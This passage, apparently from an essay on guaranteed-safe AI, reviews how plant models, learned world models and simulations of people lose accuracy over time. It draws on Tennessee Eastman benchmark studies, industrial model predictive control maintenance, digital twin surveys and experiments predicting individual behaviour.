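skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model)/(mean squared error of the simple forecast).

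A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than the simple forecast scores 0. If the simple forecast is the average of the data, statisticians call this score R².

A high R² is not always impressive. Suppose an astronomer forecasts that a planet on the Earth's orbit will be in the same place in a week. The planet moves about 0.12 times its distance from the sun in that time, so the forecast has an R² of 0.986. Over six months the planet moves to the far side of the sun, and the same method has an R² of −3.

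### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Process engineers have tested controllers and fault detectors on the same simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, since James Downs and Ernest Vogel published it in 1993. The plant has five main units: a reactor, a condenser, a separator that splits vapour from liquid, a compressor that recycles unused gas, and a stripper that purifies the product. Its eight chemical components are four reactants, two products, one by-product and one inert. Instruments measure 41 quantities. Most are flows, pressures, levels and temperatures, but 19 are compositions, whose readings arrive only every 6 to 15 minutes, after a delay. A controller can adjust 12 variables, most of them flows and valve positions.

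The simulator also has a fixed list of disturbances. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20, including sudden changes in the feed, fluctuating cooling water, a slow drift in the reaction rate and sticking valves. Five of the 20 are undisclosed, but they are written into the code like the rest. Other versions list 21 or 28.

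Ammar Khodja and colleagues trained a neural network only on fault-free runs and measured how well it detected each fault. Their score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that the network rates a faulty stretch of data as more anomalous than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score averaged 0.77 over the 20 faults. It was 0.93 for fluctuations in the condenser's cooling water but 0.50 for a sudden change in the temperature of one feed, which is one of three faults that engineers widely regard as undetectable.

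In *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report detecting the change in feed temperature. They tuned their statistical method on recordings of both normal and faulty operation. The two studies used different data and scores, so they don't show which method is better, but they suggest that it helps a lot to know in advance what can go wrong.

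This benchmark is a closed world, because its code defines every component, valve and disturbance. A supplier can deliver the wrong chemical, or a contractor can leave a valve shut, only if a programmer has written that event into the simulator. A good result therefore shows that a method can handle the dynamics of a complicated plant, but not that the list of disturbances is complete.

### Certifying controllers in simulation

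The closest experiment to guaranteed-safe AI on this benchmark is *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of whether a controller trained by reinforcement learning is safe enough to use. The operator first writes a "contract" stating how often the plant will face each kind of stress, such as noisy sensors, delays and drift. *DEPLOY-RL* uses a mix of 70% normal and 30% stressful conditions, and counts a controller as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the scenarios drawn from this mix.

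The method then has three steps:

1. It runs the controller in simulation under chosen stresses, concentrating on those that are near the boundary between success and failure and are likely under the contract.
2. A neural network predicts from these runs how risky the controller is. To allow for mistakes, the researchers check the network's predictions for 500 other controllers, rank them by how far the network underestimated the risk, and add the 451st-smallest underestimate as a safety margin.
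3. If the risk including the margin is at most 5%, the operator may use the controller. If the predicted risk exceeds 5% even without the margin, the method rejects the controller. In between, it makes no decision, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

If the new controller comes from the same population as the 500 others and the contract is accurate, the method provably has at most a 10% chance of approving an unsafe controller. Some natural practices would violate the first condition, such as retraining controllers until one passes.

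Jang and colleagues compared the method with 14 alternatives on two simulated plants, Tennessee Eastman and a paper mill. On average, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative, and it reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases. On Tennessee Eastman, the figures were 5.1% and 87.2%. The advantage was smaller when every method had to reach a decision in 85% of cases, with an error rate of 4.8% compared with 7.2% for the closest competitor.

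Conventional controllers did not do especially well in these tests. A standard PID controller, the most common kind in industry, had a failure rate of 22.3%. Robust MPC, a cautious form of model predictive control, had a failure rate of 11.2%. The researchers used a more tightly constrained version of robust MPC as the fallback, and an operator who switches to it still takes some risk.

The most relevant result for open environments is how often approved controllers were unsafe when conditions changed after certification. This share rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when the actual stresses differed from the contract by 10%. With a 30% difference it was 19.4%, and regular recalibration brought it down to 9.2%. This is a fairly clean test of stationarity, because the plants and the method stayed the same while the conditions changed. It also measures how well a guarantee holds when its world model is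 somewhat wrong. Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative", and they did not test how far the contract would differ from a real plant.

### A change of product

Many factories make several products on the same equipment, so the normal readings depend on the production schedule. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested how this affects fault detection. They ran the Tennessee Eastman plant, which makes two products, G and H, at G:H ratios of 50:50, 90:10 and 10:90.

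Their detectors were autoencoders, networks that compress the 52 recorded variables into 32 numbers and then try to reconstruct the originals. A large reconstruction error suggests that the plant is behaving in a way that was absent from the training data. One detector was trained on all three product mixes, and three others were each trained on a single mix. All four had the same design, and each raised an alarm when its error exceeded a level that 95% of normal readings stay below. At one reading every three minutes, that means about 24 false alarms a day in normal operation.

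The separate detectors did modestly better on ordinary faults, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.72 against 0.68 for the pooled detector. Islam and Carden then switched the plant to another product without signalling the change to the detectors, to imitate an attack that moves the plant to the wrong operating conditions. In the worst case, a switch from the 50:50 mix to mostly H, the pooled detector detected the change in only 2 of 9 runs. The separate detectors detected every switch.

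With only nine runs, the pooled detector's true detection rate in that case could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%. The design also partly determined the result, because the pooled detector was trained to treat all three mixes as normal, while each separate detector was in effect given the expected product. A pooled network that also received the production schedule as input might have done just as well, but Islam and Carden did not include one in the comparison.

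The experiment bears on stationarity only in a limited sense, because the laws of chemistry and the equipment stayed the same and only the operating point moved. Even so, a detector that learned what is normal from data alone could not tell an authorised change from an unauthorised one. The difference depends on what the managers intended, which isn't in the plant's readings.

### Physical balances as a substitute for data

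Patra and colleagues trained their distillation model to respect the mass and energy balances, which allows a rough test of how much conservation laws help. Their network estimates the product's composition from 16 sensor readings. The data came from eight simulated hours of operation, sampled every 30 seconds, for a total of 961 records.

The typical error in the estimated mole fraction (the share of molecules that belong to one substance) was 0.00143, about half the 0.00295 of an ordinary network of broadly similar design trained without the physics. The reported improvement of 44.6% is relative to a transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models. The improvement was 37% over another model, which partially satisfied the balances and did better than the transformer.

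The balances helped more when data were scarce. With only 30% of the training data, the physics-based network's error rose by 38% and the transformer's by 71%. This fits the theory of the stirred tank, where a balance provides information that an engineer would otherwise have to get from measurements.

Two features of the test made the simulated column easier to model than a real one. The 16 inputs included composition readings from the reboiler and the top outlet, which many operators don't have. The simulator also generated its data from much the same physical equations that the model was trained to satisfy. Some of those equations only approximate a real column. For instance, the paper's formula for how composition changes from tray to tray is inaccurate for mixtures that are far from ideal. Patra and colleagues say they want to validate the model on real plant data before recommending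 its use.

### Networks that predict orbits without learning gravity

An engineer who writes a plant model starts from known laws. A network that learns to predict from examples might not discover those laws, which matters when conditions change. Planets are a good test case because they have all the features that make a plant easier to model. Their energy is conserved, their orbits are bounded, the law of gravity does not change, their positions are visible, and they have no goals.

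In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in systems it had not seen with an R² above 0.9999, and it clearly outperformed a forecast that repeats the last position.

To test whether the network had learned gravity, the researchers trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that already calculated forces should need few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of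 five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the errors.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happened. One cause was the format of the network's data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly done so. They gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers instead. They also added noise to the training data, because without it small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away.

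The other cause was the number of past positions the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. If a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and Δt is 0.2, the straight line misses the next position by the acceleration times Δt², or 0.04. A network that is given only two positions therefore has to compute the acceleration due to gravity to predict well.

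When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, they could calculate the force from its internal values almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but they could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The second network had in effect learned Kepler's description of orbits, since it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of the network that calculated forces, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

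Anyone choosing the most accurate predictor would thus have chosen the network that had not learned the underlying law. The ellipse would be wrong if, for example, another star passed close by, whereas a network that calculated forces might be easier to correct. Liu and colleagues expect networks that calculate forces to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation and did not test it.

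Their result doesn't contradict Vafa and colleagues, because finding a quantity inside a network does not prove that the network would use it in a new task. The researchers also chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires two. Nobody has an equivalent law to suggest how much history a model of a person needs.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues found a similar gap in the Tennessee Eastman plant. Their fault detector assigns a weight to each pair of variables, and engineers often take such weights to show which variables influence which. The researchers compared the weights with 22 known physical links. None of the ten strongest pairs matched a known link, and only 2 of the top 50 did, about as many as would be expected by chance. Ranking the pairs by simple correlation put 7 known links in the top 50. The detector could still notice many faults, but an engineer who used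 its weights to trace a fault to its cause would probably look in the wrong place.

None of these experiments isolates any of the five differences between plants and open environments, because the environment was equally tidy in all of them. They show that a learned model can have the wrong structure even when the environment is tidy.

### Board games and web pages

Software environments have exact rules but no conservation of mass or energy. In the board game Othello, the state is the position of the pieces, and a network given only the list of moves has to infer that position. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network on 20 million games. The networks' top-ranked next moves were legal about 90% of the time.

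The researchers then trained the networks on small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. A network that kept track of the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.703, and a copy that had never been trained on Othello games scored 0.708. On a second measure, for telling different positions apart, the trained transformer did worse, scoring 0.624 against the untrained copy's 0.843. Other types of network gained more from training on the first measure, but also got worse on the second.

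One explanation is that the networks recover only as much of the board as is needed to find the legal moves. When the researchers had a network reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. These errors are harmless if the goal is to predict legal moves, but a safety specification may depend on the details that the network gets wrong. A verifier that used the network as a world model could then approve a bad action.

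Web pages are a more practical test. An AI agent that books travel or fills in forms would benefit from predicting what a click will do. Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, found that the language models of the time were much worse than people at recognising which page would follow an action. They then trained a model to describe only what would change from one page to the next. An agent completed more tasks when it used these descriptions to compare possible actions.

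Current agents are much more capable than those language models. But researchers commonly run tests of this kind on copies of websites that they host themselves, so the test environments are closed worlds too. On the real web, an agent cannot see the database behind a page, so observability is poor. The site's owner may redesign the page overnight, and someone else may buy the last ticket while the agent is still deciding.

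### Six years of a child's life

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known test of how well researchers can predict individual lives. The data came from a study of more than 4,000 American families, interviewed repeatedly since the birth of a child. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on each family, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also received some of the results from age 15 and had to predict the rest.

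The six outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four. A simple statistical model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

The teams' predictions also resembled each other more than they resembled the actual outcomes. This suggests that the teams had found most of what their methods could find in the data, and that the remaining differences between families depended on things the data did not contain. A child's grades, for example, may depend on one good teacher or a friend who moves away. Modern systems might find somewhat more than the machine learning of 2017 did, but no method can recover an event that happened after the last interview.

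The challenge does not isolate any of the five differences. Observability was poor despite the thousands of variables, and families' circumstances also changed. But nobody in the study saw the forecasts or had any reason to defeat them, so reflexivity and adversaries cannot explain the low scores.

### Language-model twins of individuals

More recently, researchers have asked language models to answer questions as particular people would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. When the model answered a standard social survey as each participant, its answers matched the participant's 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers as before 81% of the time. The model therefore matched their original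 answers about 85% as often as they did.

A person's own consistency is a sensible upper limit, and a useful lower limit is the score of agents given only basic demographic facts such as age, sex and race. Those agents scored about 71% on the same scale, so two hours of conversation added about 14 points.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, in which 19 studies were run on a panel of Americans and on digital twins built from detailed data about each person. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but generic characters based on demographic facts alone were equally accurate, because many people give similar answers to many questions. A stricter measure is whether people who score above average have twins who also score above average. The correlation between their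 scores was only about 0.2, which means the twins' scores can account for at most about 4% of the differences between people.

Personal details did improve the correlation. This experiment comes closest to testing observability among the experiments on people, because the researchers varied how much information the model had about each person while keeping the questions the same. But even a long questionnaire gave the model much less information about a person's next answer than a thermometer gives an engineer about the contents of a stirred tank.

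### A twin of opinions on Twitter

People's opinions also depend on other people. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) modeled two groups of Twitter users, about 700 who discussed COVID-19 and about 500 who discussed the 2020 US election. Mistral-7B, a small language model, simulated each user. The researchers gave it the user's writing style, emotional tone, number of followers and estimated stubbornness, along with the current opinions of the people who had mentioned that user. They set up the simulated users with data from the first 70% of the period studied, then ran them without further data.

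The predicted opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, were off by an average of 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election. Berjawi and colleagues compared these predictions with those of four classical models, in which people move towards a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions or ignore those who disagree too much. The best of these models had errors of 0.309 and 0.312.

Most of the improvement seems to come from knowledge of the individual. Removing the personal attributes from the model raised the errors to 0.380 and 0.299, roughly the level of the best classical model. Removing all information about other people gave errors of 0.255 and 0.195, which is still better than every classical model, even though those models are equations designed to describe social influence.

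The researchers do not directly compare the model with the simplest forecast, that nobody's opinion will change. Two of their classical models should be equivalent to that forecast when people are set to listen only to those who already agree with them exactly. But on the election data the two models have different errors at that setting, 0.371 and 0.450, so at least one of them is not a true no-change forecast. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, the model improves on a no-change forecast.

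Software assigned each user's opinion by judging how positive or negative their tweets sounded, so an angry defence of vaccines could count as opposition. Mistral-7B also dates from 2023, so its training data may have included accounts of how the events of 2020 turned out.

These were private forecasts in Grunberg and Modigliani's terms. No user saw a prediction, and nobody acted on one. A model could pass this test perfectly and still fail once a campaign used it to decide what to post.

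### Comparing skill across domains

Raw errors can't be compared between these experiments, because a mole fraction (error 0.00143) and the tone of a tweet (error 0.121) are measured in different units and vary by different amounts. Percentage improvements can also mislead. The physics-based column model and the Twitter model for COVID-19 each roughly halved a competitor's error, but the column model's competitor was already very accurate, while the Twitter model's competitor may have been less accurate than a forecast of no change.

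Comparing a model's typical error with the error from always predicting the average is more informative. The model's error is √(1 − R²) times the average's error.

| Quantity predicted | Reported score | Typical error, compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a planet (Vafa and colleagues) | R² above 0.9999 | Less than 1% |
| Composition in a simulated column (Patra and colleagues) | R² of 0.989 | 11% |
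| School grades or hardship at age 15 (Salganik and colleagues) | R² of about 0.2 | 89% |
| Eviction and three other outcomes by age 15 (Salganik and colleagues) | R² of about 0.05 | 97% |
| Answers of individuals (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation of about 0.2 | 98% at best |
| Tone of tweets (Berjawi and colleagues) | No comparison with an average | Unknown |

The 11% figure for the column is approximate. Using the spread that Patra and colleagues report for their whole dataset would give 18%.

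The gap between the physical and human rows is very large, but part of it comes from the difference between the tasks. The column model estimated the composition at the moment of the sensor readings, while the Fragile Families teams had to predict outcomes six years ahead. Nobody could forecast the composition in a real column at noon on a given day six years from now, but an engineer could still give useful bounds for it, because the column's physical limits would be the same. A child's grades have no comparable bounds apart from the ends of the grading scale.

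The physical rows also come from simulators, while the human rows come from real people. A real column is harder to predict than a simulated one because it has leaks, dirt and faulty sensors, and a simulated person who followed a fixed rule would be easy to predict. The table therefore probably overstates the difference between real plants and real people, though simulation is unlikely to explain all of a gap this wide.

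### When the AI changes the people being modelled

In all the experiments on people described above, the researchers kept their predictions to themselves. An AI that talks to its users can change the opinions its world model is supposed to predict, which is the problem that the theory of performative prediction describes. None of those experiments measured the size of this effect.

To isolate reflexivity, an experimenter would have to vary what the AI does to people and keep everything else the same. Suppose a model forecasts that 50% of a group will support a policy. The experimenter gives a randomly chosen half of the group a chatbot that argues for the policy, and gives the other half one that never mentions it. If support is 60% in the first half and 50% in the second, the forecast is off by 10 points only in the half whose chatbot argued for the policy. To avoid that error, the model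 would have had to predict what the chatbot would say and how people would respond.

A chemical reactor also responds to its controller, but the valves and the heat in the feed limit its range of responses. The designer of a persuasive AI would have to find the corresponding limit on people's responses by experiment, and a limit measured for one chatbot might not hold for a more persuasive successor.

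## What operating plants and their engineers report

Engineers in working plants also depend on old measurements that may no longer be accurate. A predictive controller can stay in service for years while the equipment wears, the raw materials change and the people who installed it leave. Operating records and surveys give some idea of how accurate its model remains.

Model predictive controllers can be a small share of a plant's controllers. *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* (Kano and Ogawa, 2009) lists 5,006 PID loops, more than 500 conventional refinements of them, and 56 model predictive controllers at Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant. A PID loop compares a reading with its target and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference, without forecasting. The predictive controllers set the targets for these loops. If someone switches one off, the loops keep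 working and operators choose the targets themselves, as they did before it was installed.

### How a plant model goes out of date

Suppose a controller heats a liquid with steam, and its model predicts that opening the steam valve by one percentage point will raise the temperature by 0.5 °C within 20 minutes. Engineers call this ratio the gain. Over several months, deposits build up on the heating surface, and the real gain falls to 0.3 °C per point. When the controller next has to raise the temperature by 3 °C, it opens the valve by 6 points and gets only 1.8 °C. It measures the shortfall of 1.2 °C, opens the valve by another 2.4 points, and repeats the correction every 20 minutes. After an hour, the temperature is within 0.2 °C of the target.

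The controller still works, so people may not notice that its model is very inaccurate. But the controller now takes longer to reach the target and needs 10 points of valve travel instead of 6. If the valve has only 8 points left, the liquid stays 0.6 °C too cold.

The same arithmetic shows how inaccurate such a controller's model can be before control fails. If the real gain is 50% above or below the model's, each correction halves the remaining error. If it is more than twice the model's, each correction makes the error larger, and the temperature swings ever more widely. Real controllers are more complicated, but Kano and Ogawa report that MPC can keep a plant stable despite parameter errors of about 50%.

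Repairs can also make a model wrong. If engineers update the model's gain to 0.3 and a maintenance crew then cleans the heating surface, the actual gain jumps back to 0.5. The controller's next adjustment, meant to add 3 °C, adds 5 °C.

Fouling is one of several reasons a plant's model loses accuracy. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) combines the views of a seller and a user of control systems, since Forbes works for the supplier Honeywell and his co-author Patwardhan for the oil company Saudi Aramco. It also lists changes in the rate and quality of the feedstock, worn instruments and new operating strategies. A heavier crude oil needs more heat to boil, so the same valve movement has less effect on a column than before. An ageing catalyst alters the reaction and makes soft sensors less accurate, which are formulas that estimate product quality from temperatures and pressures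 when no analyser can measure it directly.

Faulty valves and sensors cause errors even when the model of the heater is perfect. A sticking valve ignores small commands and then jumps, so the temperature cycles around its target. Valve faults are hard to diagnose from data alone. At Sumitomo Chemical, a diagnostic program flagged 12 valves in 118 control loops, and four of the 12 had actually developed trouble. If a thermometer drifts until it reads 2 °C too high, the controller holds the liquid 2 °C too cold while the control-room display shows it on target. Data reconciliation can expose such a drift if the plant has redundant meters. Kano and Ogawa report that when a soft sensor and an analyser disagree, engineers generally assume the soft sensor is wrong, although a blocked sampling line can make the analyser wrong.

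Changes in the market can also make a model obsolete. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) describes a plant that installs its controller when it can sell everything it makes, so the aim is maximum output. Demand then falls, and the aim becomes minimum cost. The plant now runs at a lower rate, where it responds differently and reaches different limits. A valve that used to have room to move may be fully open or shut, so the controller has to use inputs that nobody tuned for the purpose. The model no longer describes the plant's operating conditions, even though no equipment has worn out or broken.

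In refineries these errors usually grow without clear warning. Malik and Wicmandy (2026), in *Next-gen digital twins*, write that staff may accept small deviations as normal variability until planning assumptions no longer match what the plant can do. They work for KBC, a Yokogawa company, and their article promotes automated model maintenance, so they benefit if the problem looks serious. But their account is plausible, because feedback in the steam heater hides the error from anyone who watches only the temperature.

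### How engineers find and repair the mismatch

Saudi Aramco maintains more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities. Site staff check daily or weekly whether the controllers are switched on and whether their valves have room to move. Specialists check the quality of the models monthly or quarterly, and managers receive figures on use and financial benefit quarterly or half-yearly. This schedule is practical because, as Forbes and colleagues put it, "most chemical processes do not change very quickly or frequently".

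When a controller's performance falls, engineers have to find out which part of its model is causing the problem. A controller with 10 inputs and 20 outputs can have up to 200 sub-models, one for the effect of each input on each output. Rebuilding all of them would waste a lot of work if only a few are faulty. *Recent Development of Process Control Technology through Industry-University Collaboration in Japan* (Kano, 2010) reports a statistical method that finds the faulty ones from routine operating data. Engineers have applied it successfully to a distillation process at Mitsubishi Chemical.

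When a controller performs poorly, changing its settings is sometimes quicker than changing its model. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* proposes retuning first and using a new model only if that fails.

To build a new model, engineers usually run a step test, in which they move an input up and down by small amounts and record what happens to the outputs. They repeat this many times because the outputs also fluctuate when the input is held still. Suppose the temperature in the steam example varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and each test moves the valve by 2 points, which changes the temperature by 0.6 °C. Comparing one reading before a step with one after it estimates this change with a standard error of about 0.4 °C, which is too large to be useful. Averaging 50 independent comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.06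 °C, or 10% of the effect. At 40 minutes per comparison, that takes about 33 hours.

Kano and Ogawa say that a plant test sometimes takes two weeks. Newer software shortens the test by moving several inputs at once while the controller keeps running. At an Aramco refinery, engineers tested seven inputs of a catalytic reformer, a unit that upgrades petrol components, in about four days. They started fitting the new model (re-identification) after the first day.

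The software grades each sub-model by its uncertainty and prediction errors, but an engineer still selects the data, compares the new model with the old one and tries to work out what changed in the plant. Forbes and colleagues consider this last task essential, because an engineer who doesn't know why the model changed will struggle to support it. Many engineers also prefer very simple models, with a gain, a delay and a response time, even when a more complicated model would fit better. Someone who isn't a control specialist can check whether those three numbers are plausible.

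If a plant behaves differently under different conditions, engineers can give each operating region its own model. For example, a paper machine may make many grades of paper, from light to heavy. Engineers group the grades by weight, fit a model to a representative grade in each group, and have the controller switch models when production changes. In the Japanese survey, switching between several linear models was the most popular proposal for handling changing or nonlinear processes, at 28% of answers. The method requires a list of the regions, which a paper mill has because its managers decide what to make.

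Fully automatic updating is difficult because a plant under good control hardly varies, so its data contain little information about how it would respond to a large change. Kano and Ogawa warn that a soft sensor that keeps refitting itself to such data adapts too closely to a narrow range of conditions and then fails outside it. Such a sensor also can't cope with abrupt changes. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), Chen, Tsai and colleagues add a safeguard by replacing the old neural network with an updated one only if a statistical test shows that the new one predicts better. They tested this on two simulated systems, including a metal 3D printer, and note that there are still few methods for checking an update in real time.

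Formal guarantees have played little part in this work. In the Japanese survey, all 19 respondents said they did not use H∞ control, a method that can guarantee stability for any model error within stated bounds. In 2015, Forbes and colleagues wrote that commercial software estimated how uncertain its models were, but that the controllers did not explicitly use the estimates. These sources are old and practice may have changed, but they suggest that the plants of the time stayed under control mainly through feedback, spare margin and human attention. Their record is therefore weaker support for guaranteed-safe AI than it might appear.

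### How often predictive controllers fall out of use

In Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020), Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally state that companies without regular model maintenance turn off about 65% of their advanced-control projects in the second and third years. They add that performance declines very little at first but substantially later. They cite a 2006 trade article, a report from the consultancy ARC Advisory Group and a private communication for the 65% figure.

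The trade article, in Oil & Gas Journal, divides predictive controllers into four groups. It reports that 25% fail within months and 40% within about three years, when they have inadequate support and no monitoring. Another 25% have good support but no monitoring and deliver reduced benefits. The remaining 10% have both and deliver increased benefits. The first two figures add up to 65%, which is probably the source of the later number, although in the original many of the failures come well before the second year.

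The article doesn't say how many controllers these percentages describe or who counted them. It is also the first of two articles, and the second presents a software product for maintaining controllers. The 65% is therefore best treated as an estimate by experienced practitioners rather than a measured failure rate, though it is believable that neglected controllers often fail.

The same article cites two more favourable figures. A survey by Shell found that advanced controllers were running 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon found 77%. These figures may come from better-maintained sites. A controller can also count as running when operators have set its limits so tightly that it does almost nothing.

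The Japanese survey has a clearer origin. A task force of engineers and academics sent it to member companies of a national committee on process systems engineering, and the answers covered 305 applications of MPC. Forbes and colleagues cite it as showing that 33% of MPC users considered the response to performance deterioration a major problem. But the percentages for maintenance problems in the survey's table add up to 100, so the 33% appears to be a share of answers rather than users. The most common answer, at 44%, was the difficulty of passing engineering skills from experienced staff to others.

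These sources record whether people kept using a controller and what they complained about, but not how the model's prediction error grew over the years. Use and complaints depend on money and patience as well as accuracy. Mayo and colleagues found that companies seldom budget for recalibration when they approve a project, so a model may go out of use because nobody has time to repair it. An abandoned controller is also much less serious than a failed safety guarantee, because the plant usually loses some profit and its simpler control loops keep running.

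### Operators and managers as causes

The Brazilian company Braskem investigated why its controllers lost performance on 11 polymer production lines at seven sites. *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time* (Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, 2013) lists poor process models and faulty instruments among the causes, but its longest lists concern people and management. Operators lacked training or did not trust the system, and they were reluctant to turn a controller back on if they didn't know why someone had turned it off. Managers approved changes to the process, introduced new product grades that required new models, and took too long to fix reported problems. The company also lost knowledge when staff left.

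Moreira and colleagues don't give the frequency of each cause, so a longer list of causes is only weak evidence that those causes matter more. But the Oil & Gas Journal article also describes organisational factors as more critical than technical ones. Braskem's remedy was a fixed routine of daily checks on each application, monthly reports and meetings, and yearly training and audits.

Operators may intervene even when a controller is working correctly. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper dryer in which two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. When the second steam supply reached its limit, the predictive controller let the moisture at the first point drift off target to bring the second point closer to its target. An operator used to separate control loops might conclude that the controller had overreacted and switch it off for the rest of the shift. Other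 operators make the opposite mistake and leave everything to the controller. At Saudi Aramco, operators used controllers clearly more at sites where they had attended basic training.

Operators may also have to switch off a system that nobody can explain. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, said in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that in this situation "the operator is obligated to turn it off".

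Less drastic interventions are harder to notice. *Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025) concerns a controller with 47 variables at the Slovnaft refinery in Slovakia. Operators loosen some of its limits and tighten others to suit the conditions, so the controller in use differs from the one its engineers designed. A proof about the original design would not automatically apply to it.

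Operators can also keep poor habits for a long time. One skilled operator at Mizushima recalled that staff had run an ethylene column at constant pressure for more than 20 years. When the new predictive controller lowered the pressure and increased production, he was astonished at how much they had been losing.

Some facts about a plant are known only to its operators. In *FacProcessTwin*, Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build digital twins of 16 production processes from an Australian food manufacturer's written procedures. They note that such documents may describe the safety steps in general terms but leave operators to decide when to change a machine setting. The system recovered 214 of the 225 documented steps and built each twin in about a sixth of the time manual work took.

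The harder part was matching live sensor readings to the right steps. A steriliser had two temperature readings, for example, and the documents did not make clear which one belonged to the step that makes the food safe. When the researchers had a simpler version of the system match such ambiguous readings without help, it got 75% of them wrong and gave no warning. The full system made no such errors, largely because it was designed to ask an operator. The test covered only one manufacturer's documents, but it shows that a model with the right equations can still take its data from the wrong sensor.

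Plants therefore contain some of the human behaviour that makes open environments hard to model, because operators react to the controller and their reactions change how the plant runs. But operators have few options. They can change a limit, take manual control or switch the controller off, and an engineer can walk to the control room and ask them why.

### Digital twins in practice

The National Academies found that publications on digital twins concentrate on creating and deploying them and rarely cover maintaining them. A twin that passed its tests on installation may not be valid a year later. The National Academies' report concludes that validation must be continual and adapt whenever the physical system, the model, the data or the decision changes.

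The report also finds that methods for checking a model's accuracy work best for equations that describe one component or one branch of physics, and are less mature for models fitted to data and for systems that couple many components. Modeling an AI's social surroundings would require both fitting models to data and coupling many components. The committee heard repeatedly that publicity about digital twins "outweighs the evidence base of success", and concluded that misinformation and disagreement between fields make it hard to tell what is true from what is aspirational.

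Recent surveys support this caution. For *An Expert Survey on Models and Digital Twins*, Reif, Dittler and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 German contacts how they used digital models and received 30 valid responses. Twenty-seven respondents used models during development and 22 during design, but only 7 synchronised a model with the physical equipment. The other 23 therefore lacked what the National Academies consider essential to a digital twin. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own network, and more than half of the respondents were in academia. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a literature review which found that fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated feedback from the model to the physical system.

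Chemical engineers have made similar complaints. In *Digital Twins in the Chemical Process Industries*, Tanner and Newbery, who both advise the Institution of Chemical Engineers on digital technology, write that vendors would like people to think everyone needs a digital twin. They believe a well-built twin can improve training and operation, but they stress that twins are complex and expensive, that a named person must be responsible for keeping each one up to date, and that a human needs to check even automatic updates periodically. They also see an advantage in models based on physical equations, which can predict events that have not happened before, such as taking a reactor out of service.

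Suppliers have begun to sell model upkeep separately. GEA, which makes equipment for dairies and food factories, offers a subscription that includes remote monitoring and model maintenance, as Nielsen, Theisen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling a Process Control Product*. They say models decay because equipment wears, sensors drift, and recipes and production targets change.

Few practitioners are trying to model people. In *A survey on the industry's perception of digital twins*, Fett, Zwickler and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people with experience of digital twins which types were most relevant to them. Processes and connected devices came first with 54%, while 33% chose cities and 11% chose humans.

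### Whether the same repairs would work among people

The mismatch between a plant and its model usually develops gradually, and engineers can measure it and correct it by experiment. An AI that acts among people may have some of these advantages, depending on what it does.

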